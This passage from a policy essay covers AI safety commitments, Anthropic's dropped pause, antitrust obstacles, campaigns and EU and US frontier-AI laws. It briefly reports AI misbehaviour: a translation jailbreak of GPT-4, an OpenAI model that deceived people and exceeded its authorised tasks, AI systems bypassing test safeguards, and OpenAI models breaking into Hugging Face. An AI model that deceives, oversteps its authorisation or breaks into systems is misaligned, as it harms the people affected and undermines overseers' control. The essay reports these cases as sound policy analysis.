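|---|---|---|
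| Subject | Severe risks from the most capable models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
| What companies would produce | A safety framework | Anonymised usage statistics; better tests in under-represented languages |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Next summit, for the usage statistics |
| Limit on what a company may build or release | Yes, above its own thresholds | None |
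| Reporting | The company's own publications | Existing channels, such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework |

The usage statistics are meant to help governments understand AI's effect on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", as India's technology ministry put it in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). They are useful because the companies hold records that no statistical office has. But records of what people ask a chatbot cannot show whom an employer decided not to hire, and researchers think the American white-collar shortfall comes from slower hiring. The pledge was also easy to make, since Anthropic had already been publishing such statistics for a year.

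The second pledge is also relevant to safety. In 2023 researchers at Brown University showed that people could often get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. Better tests in such languages could reveal similar weaknesses, but the companies promised only to find out whether their models work well for more people.

Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris statement, was milder this time. He told Nolan (2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome omitted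 these risks.

### Anthropic drops its pause

On 24 February 2026, five days after the New Delhi announcement, Anthropic replaced its policy, which it had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In the new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It lists the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

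Its main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but longer laboratory studies haven't shown that it is high either. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers.

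Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Crossing the next threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic could not build in time without stopping work, perhaps for years. That put pressure on the people assessing a model to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky also says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He helped METR design such policies in 2023 to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out measures that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

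The old promise was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

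The critics mostly accept that the old policy had become unworkable, but they object that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises it had benefited from, and that this would make later agreements harder among companies and between companies and governments. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but thinks people should judge a revision on its merits. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and the organisers cited the dropped pause.

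Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively but came to see it more favourably. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not have kept. They also value the new public list of safety goals and the new reports, due every three to six months, on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic still largely checks its own work. It must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could do two years' worth of AI progress in one and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

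Neither side makes much of the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets Anthropic continue because its competitors do. But the commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did so at length. It probably complied with the letter of the Seoul text while giving up its strictest promise.

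Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest. The board must approve any change, after consultation with a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, and the company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

### Why a careful company may give way

An invented example shows how competition can undermine such promises. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 20, and each has a rule to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. If only one relaxes its rule, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. Each relaxed rule also costs each company 4, because an accident would bring lawsuits and mistrust on the whole industry.

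| | B keeps its rule | B relaxes its rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rule | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 11 |
| A relaxes its rule | A 11, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps its rule, A gets 11 by relaxing and 10 by keeping. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by keeping. A therefore gains by relaxing in either case, and so does B. Both relax and get 2 each, although they would get 10 each if both kept their rules.

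A modest law that fined a company 2 for relaxing its rule would solve the problem. Relaxing would then get A 9 instead of 11 if B kept its rule, and 0 instead of 2 if B relaxed, so A would do better to keep its rule in both cases.

The result also depends on the losses from an accident. If the companies lost more than 5 from each relaxed rule, each would do better to keep its rule whatever the other did. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the industry, and a company that counted their losses as its own might well put the figure above 5. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic is about this number. Some people want it to stop even if its competitors continue, because they think the danger is great enough to justify falling behind. Anthropic thinks the world would be even more dangerous if it fell behind.

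Anthropic has tried to solve this problem by making some promises conditional. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risk, it promises to match them and to delay its own models until it can. In the example, if each company promised to keep its rule as long as the other did, and could see what the other was doing, neither could get 11 for long. They would be choosing between 10 and 2. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. One secretive competitor would be enough to release it from the promise.

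Karnofsky is more pessimistic than his employer's text, and writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If a competitor cares so much about being first that it prefers an open race to a joint pause, even a perfectly visible joint promise won't stop it from racing.

### The legal obstacle to a joint promise

AI companies that want to stop development together face American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. An agreement to delay better products would leave customers with worse ones, much as a cartel would.

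Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

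The subscribers have a difficult case if they have only public statements. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that point to an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. A signed promise to pause together would supply that evidence. The companies' good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that a trade group cannot defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

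Much safety work carries less antitrust risk. Companies can share research on how to detect a dangerous fault, and each can set its own thresholds, as the Seoul signatories did. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on what the government should do. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a good precedent by announcing that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

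Guidance from regulators would probably be enough for sharing test results. It would do less for a joint pause, since regulators can say only how they will enforce the law, and private plaintiffs, like the subscribers who sued in September, can still go to court. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the pandemic to let manufacturers coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it for a pause would require an administration that wanted one, and such an administration could also ask Congress for a law binding every company.

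### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies sometimes hold back on their own, even under competition. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

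This was a real sacrifice, and no law seems to have required it. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result, and it could have released the model without breaking any promise that outsiders could enforce. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI reported that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

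Commercial interest may explain part of the decision, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their computers. In the two-company example, this would give each company a stronger reason to keep the rule. Companies are therefore more likely to restrain themselves over faults that annoy customers than over dangers to other people, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

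### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause, it refused to give up two limits on military use. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", the standard in its January strategy. Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement explaining the limits on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and offered to work with the department on improving this. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for other military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

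The next day, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The formal designation followed in early March. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, so its limits rest largely on existing law and policy.

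Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco provisionally blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's needs during a war than to the company's financial losses. The two rulings allowed Anthropic to work with civilian agencies again but let the Pentagon exclude the company from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

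Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a promise under heavy pressure if the limit is clear and the decision is immediate. thezvi, a harsh critic of the dropped pause, gave Anthropic credit for this, and has more hope for a stand a company takes now than for one it promises to take later. But the refusal limited only what Anthropic sold. The Pentagon had another supplier within a day, much as company B takes most of the market when only company A keeps its rule. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a binding rule, and the voluntary military texts many have endorsed would not have stopped the Pentagon from making its request.

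### Precedent or excuse?

The strongest argument for company promises is that legislators can copy them. Anthropic says policies like its own helped inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, all of which require some developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for these rules, and Velasco and colleagues say the EU code built on the summits' commitments. The Carnegie Endowment has described voluntary commitments as a floor for agreement on the most serious risks, not a replacement for regulation.

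Karnofsky's account of his aims in 2023 is more guarded. Company practice would be the minimum that laws built on if politicians turned out to care about the risks, and it might be the best anyone could get if they didn't.

The opposing charge is that promises relieve governments of pressure to act, and there is some evidence for it. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether the voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But ministers at the Seoul summit also planned to work out thresholds of their own, so the companies' promises did not immediately end government work on the subject. That work lapsed in Paris, after a new host had changed the agenda. The promises may have made that easier by suggesting that somebody was dealing with the problem, but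 nobody has shown that ministers reasoned this way. In the United States, Anthropic found that its policy did not lead governments to follow as it had hoped. It blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, which would probably have delayed federal rules even without company promises.

The precedent argument is stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. Legislators have mainly copied the duty to write a framework, publish it and report on it, which is easy for a company to do and for an official to verify. They have been slower to copy the promise to stop. Anthropic has now made its own promise conditional on what its competitors do, and the tests meant to show when to stop have proved ambiguous. Williams and Freund conclude from Anthropic's own argument that a company that believes no company can reasonably stop alone should press much harder for a law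 that makes all of them stop together.

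## Do campaigns and national laws bring excluded risks back?

Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the Seoul promises into legal duties. Campaigners have held counter-summits, marched, gone on hunger strike and collected the signatures of Nobel laureates, but it is hard to show that any of this changed an official text. Campaigners have had the most effect when they helped a legislator with a specific bill.

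### Events beside the summits

The AI Fringe, a week of public events in London, ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the unions' letter to Rishi Sunak that week, recruited a panel of eleven members of the public by lottery, took them to the sessions and helped them write recommendations on governing AI. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, before the panel had finished, so the panel cannot have influenced it.

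Side events usually come too late to change a summit text, because diplomats settle most of it beforehand. In June 2026, critics of the G7 held a counter-summit on AI and inequality while G7 leaders met in Evian, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). There is no sign that it altered a G7 decision. Such meetings may help groups agree on common demands for later summits, but any effect would take years to show.

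India let almost anyone into its summit, and several campaign groups concluded afterwards that industry had set the agenda. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, told AFP that the wide endorsement of the New Delhi declaration showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She pointed to the endorsement by the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Other details in the AFP report, which Khaleej Times carried, support her. India held the text back for a day to collect more signatures, and the day before its release the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could endorse the declaration because it imposed no rules. These details show that the text suited Washington, but not quite that companies shaped it.

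Amnesty International complained that the summit had produced no commitment to stop harmful uses such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. A coalition of digital-rights groups added that the organisers had not taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight. By then the EU and California had already imposed some transparency duties and some independent oversight on developers of the most capable models.

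### Protest

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Ministers at the summit planned to set thresholds for severe risk, which fell far short of a halt. Officials had already been preparing the meeting for months when the protests took place.

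PauseAI got further with a narrower complaint. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed report on the model's safety tests until more than a month later. PauseAI, a small protest group, argued that this broke the Seoul commitments and asked for the report, which the French hosts had not requested. It brought about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians made the same charge in a letter organised by PauseAI. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments, and no official text changed.

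In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike, one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and the other, Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop building stronger models if the other companies did. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause that everybody joined, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi had demanded, but it came months later and Hassabis had long said he would prefer a slower pace, so the strike may not have prompted it. Hassabis also made no commitment to pause while any competitor continued.

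Stop Killer Robots had an easier task in 2013 than PauseAI has now. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could add autonomous weapons to their programme at an annual meeting, and campaigners knew which delegates to lobby. No comparable body can order a pause in AI development, so PauseAI has to persuade governments to create one first.

### Signed appeals

The appeal with the clearest effect came before the Bletchley summit. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Sunak said the next day that his government was looking at it very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the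 European Commission, read the statement out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Sunak had met the same company heads a few days before the statement came out, so he may already have been considering a summit. Still, both leaders referred to the statement publicly, which is stronger evidence of influence than there is for later campaigns.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. A red line here is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that governments agree is too dangerous to allow. The signatories asked governments for an international agreement that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The call began with more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers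 call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The organisers now list over 300 people and 90 organisations.

They chose not to propose particular red lines, leaving those to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and uncontrolled cyberattacks, which governments have divided among separate forums. The call itself also mentions mass unemployment. This approach made it easy for people with different worries to sign, but it gave governments no specific proposal to accept or reject.

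Signing also required little. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, is on the list of organisations that signed, although it had not yet delivered the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

Governments will not meet the deadline. By early December 2026 they had not begun negotiating an agreement of this kind. The closest they have come is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement issued on 21 September 2026 by the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders and ministers asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together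 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is oddly addressed to companies, since only governments can make a test mandatory, and the EU members among the signatories already had a law that does so. The third request commits nobody to an institution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by the following day.

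The appeal may have influenced this statement indirectly. The leaders said they were acting because AI systems had recently bypassed test safeguards and broken into real systems, and because leading scientists and executives had issued warnings. Many of those scientists had signed the Red Lines call. Volker Türk, the UN human-rights chief, had also already called for international red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. But the leaders avoided the phrase "red lines", and the July break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain their timing.

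Two of the campaign's organisers effectively conceded the deadline three days later. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other groups welcomed the leaders' call, which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed by then, and asked all governments to open negotiations on thresholds "now". They also made a more specific demand than any in the original call, that governments limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until it is safe. The limit would use a common threshold that independent experts can verify. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own thresholds.

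On 9 November 2026, France signed a declaration on AI safety and security with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, returning to a subject it had let drop at its own summit 21 months earlier (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ten companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta and Amazon were not on the initial list.

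Four civil-society and research groups also signed, including SaferAI, whose founder, Siméon Campos, had criticised the Paris summit in 2025. Nothing public shows which phrases these groups wrote. But they had gone from complaining about a French text to signing one, which is better evidence of influence than the number of signatures.

António Guterres set another deadline at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, when he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

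### Banning superintelligence, and shaming a company

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, all signed, and the total passed 100,000 within weeks. Critics could fairly ask how scientists would agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it, and supporters would reply that the builders should have to prove it is.

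No government has adopted the ban. The Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, titled his response to the September 2026 UN speeches *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. The written call the leaders signed does not mention superintelligence. They asked for tests, standards and a possible institution. The American and Chinese governments, which would have to enforce a ban, have agreed only to a dialogue on risks and benefits.

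ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefed members of the British Parliament one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but a year later Britain still had no such law.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety turned to a single company, organising a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported it under the headline *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, as well as some people who want AI to advance faster.

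The timing was shrewd, because a company about to sell shares has to worry about what investors think of its promises. By early December, no official decision had followed and Anthropic had not restored its pause, and even complete success would bind only that one company.

Other campaigners went to court. On 12 November a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike a summit, a judge can order a company to stop, but only after finding that an existing law allows it. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour stricter rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator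 who wrote the state's RAISE Act.

### How Seoul's promises became duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, protect those models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Because the Act's wording is general, the European Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, chaired one of the drafting groups. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

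The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first two cover both examples that ministers gave in Seoul. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines measurable levels of risk, tests each model against them and sends the results to the EU's AI Office before release.

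In a hypothetical case, a company decides not to release any model that more than doubles the rate at which amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Its tests show an 80 per cent increase, which is under the limit. But the code requires a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the margin takes the estimate over 100 per cent, the company must either add safeguards and test again or hold the model back.

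This comes closer than any other law to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above a threshold. As in Seoul, the company sets the threshold, though the AI Office can now ask the company to justify it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, must now give the AI Office a framework if it has a model above the threshold.

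### California, New York and Illinois

The role of campaign groups is easiest to show in the American laws. California lets organisations formally sponsor bills, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Large technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener used its report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Encode also sponsored. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

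New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and the agreed version dropped the ban. This was the second time a governor kept such a ban out of law after legislators had passed it.

Both laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

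| | EU Code of Practice with the AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published, and the company must follow it | Published, and the company must follow it |
| Thresholds | Set by the company, which must justify them | Set by the company | Set by the company |
| Duty to hold a model back | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
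| Outside evaluation | Usually required | Company must disclose whether it took place | Company must disclose whether it took place |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
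| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has since gone further on checking compliance. Its SB 315 requires an independent auditor to review whether a company follows its own policies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The bill passed with almost unanimous support from both parties.

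Under these state laws, a company that breaks its own safety policy risks a fine as well as bad publicity. The first public dispute showed that enforcement depends on how the company worded its policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had signed the Red Lines call, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act alone over long periods.

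A company can also change its safety policy. California requires it to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic did so on the day it dropped its commitment to pause, so the law would not have stopped it.

Incident reporting also has gaps. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death or injury, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so whether the law required a report depends on how one reads the deception clause. Under the EU code, a serious cyberattack by a model is reportable within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

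The sponsors of the three American laws do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September, months after the laws passed, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked the leading companies to agree at once on a joint plan for slowing development, with outside verification. They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. A joint slowdown would run into the antitrust problem the companies already face.

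### Postponed in Europe, contested in Washington

The EU has weakened its protection for workers more than its rules on catastrophic risk. The AI Act classes software that recruits, evaluates or dismisses people as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. These requirements were meant to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. More than 100 civil-society organisations had objected to the wider package of changes. The timetable for the rules on the most capable models did not change.

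The European Commission also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Hersey reported that the Commission announced the decision within hours of von der Leyen's speech to the Paris summit, in which she had promised to cut red tape. The mood in Paris thus coincided with a change in planned legislation as well as in the summit's declaration, although industry had opposed the directive for years.

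In the United States, the threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, after state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups protested. This is one of the clearest victories for campaigners on any of these subjects, though it blocked a measure they opposed and created no new rule.

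President Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and he threatened to withhold federal grants. Six months later, the Associated Press found that the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money under the order. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

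Congress has since become more willing to offer federal rules in exchange for blocking state ones. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. It would also put most of the state rules into federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent body every six months to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. No state law goes that far. Illinois requires audits, but only of compliance. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

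In September, Senate negotiators went further. Their draft bill would impose a duty of care on companies, override state laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed it, the bill would be stronger than any promise companies made in Seoul, because officials would decide when a model must not be released.

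The federal proposal has changed a lot since 2025, when it was a ten-year ban on state rules with no federal rules in their place. State laws probably account for some of the change, because companies that dislike following several sets of rules have a reason to accept a single set, and the June 2026 draft borrowed its structure from California. The July break-in came before the Senate draft and may explain why senators wanted a power to block.

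### Costs that voters can settle locally

Local votes can address some risks without a diplomatic forum. In the New Delhi declaration, governments stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI but did not require anyone to save power. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents had complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A town controls its own land, so its vote takes effect, but a company can build in the next county and cause the same problems there.

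Job loss is harder to settle this way, but Connecticut has made a start. It now requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell its labour department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal draft of June would add 60 days' notice and an estimate of the share of job losses due to AI. Neither rule would save jobs, but officials would get figures from employers instead of inferring them from job advertisements.

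### Whom the laws reach

These laws depend on a company having something to lose where they apply. A company that sells in the EU risks fines and exclusion from a large market, and California can pursue companies with offices there. A Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have neither staff nor revenue in either place. The EU's rules formally cover such a model if the developer offers it in Europe, but officials cannot recall copies that people already have. Western laws are therefore unlikely to make the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments publish their missing frameworks. China regulates its own companies, though mainly through rules on content, labelling and registration.

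The laws also leave out smaller companies. The revenue threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, but with a cheaper way of training models, a company that the American laws barely regulate could build a model with a dangerous ability.

None of these laws regulates how armed forces use AI. The AI Act has a military exemption. California's law has nearly the same effect because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a company need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. New York's definition closely follows California's. But the duties attach to the model, so they still apply when the army is one of its customers.

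When no law bans a use of AI, companies have no statute to rely on if a government wants something their own policies forbid. No American statute banned fully autonomous weapons when Anthropic refused to supply Claude for them, and its first success in court rested instead on the government's retaliation. Congress has legislated on one part of military AI. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no company or officer faces a penalty under this provision.
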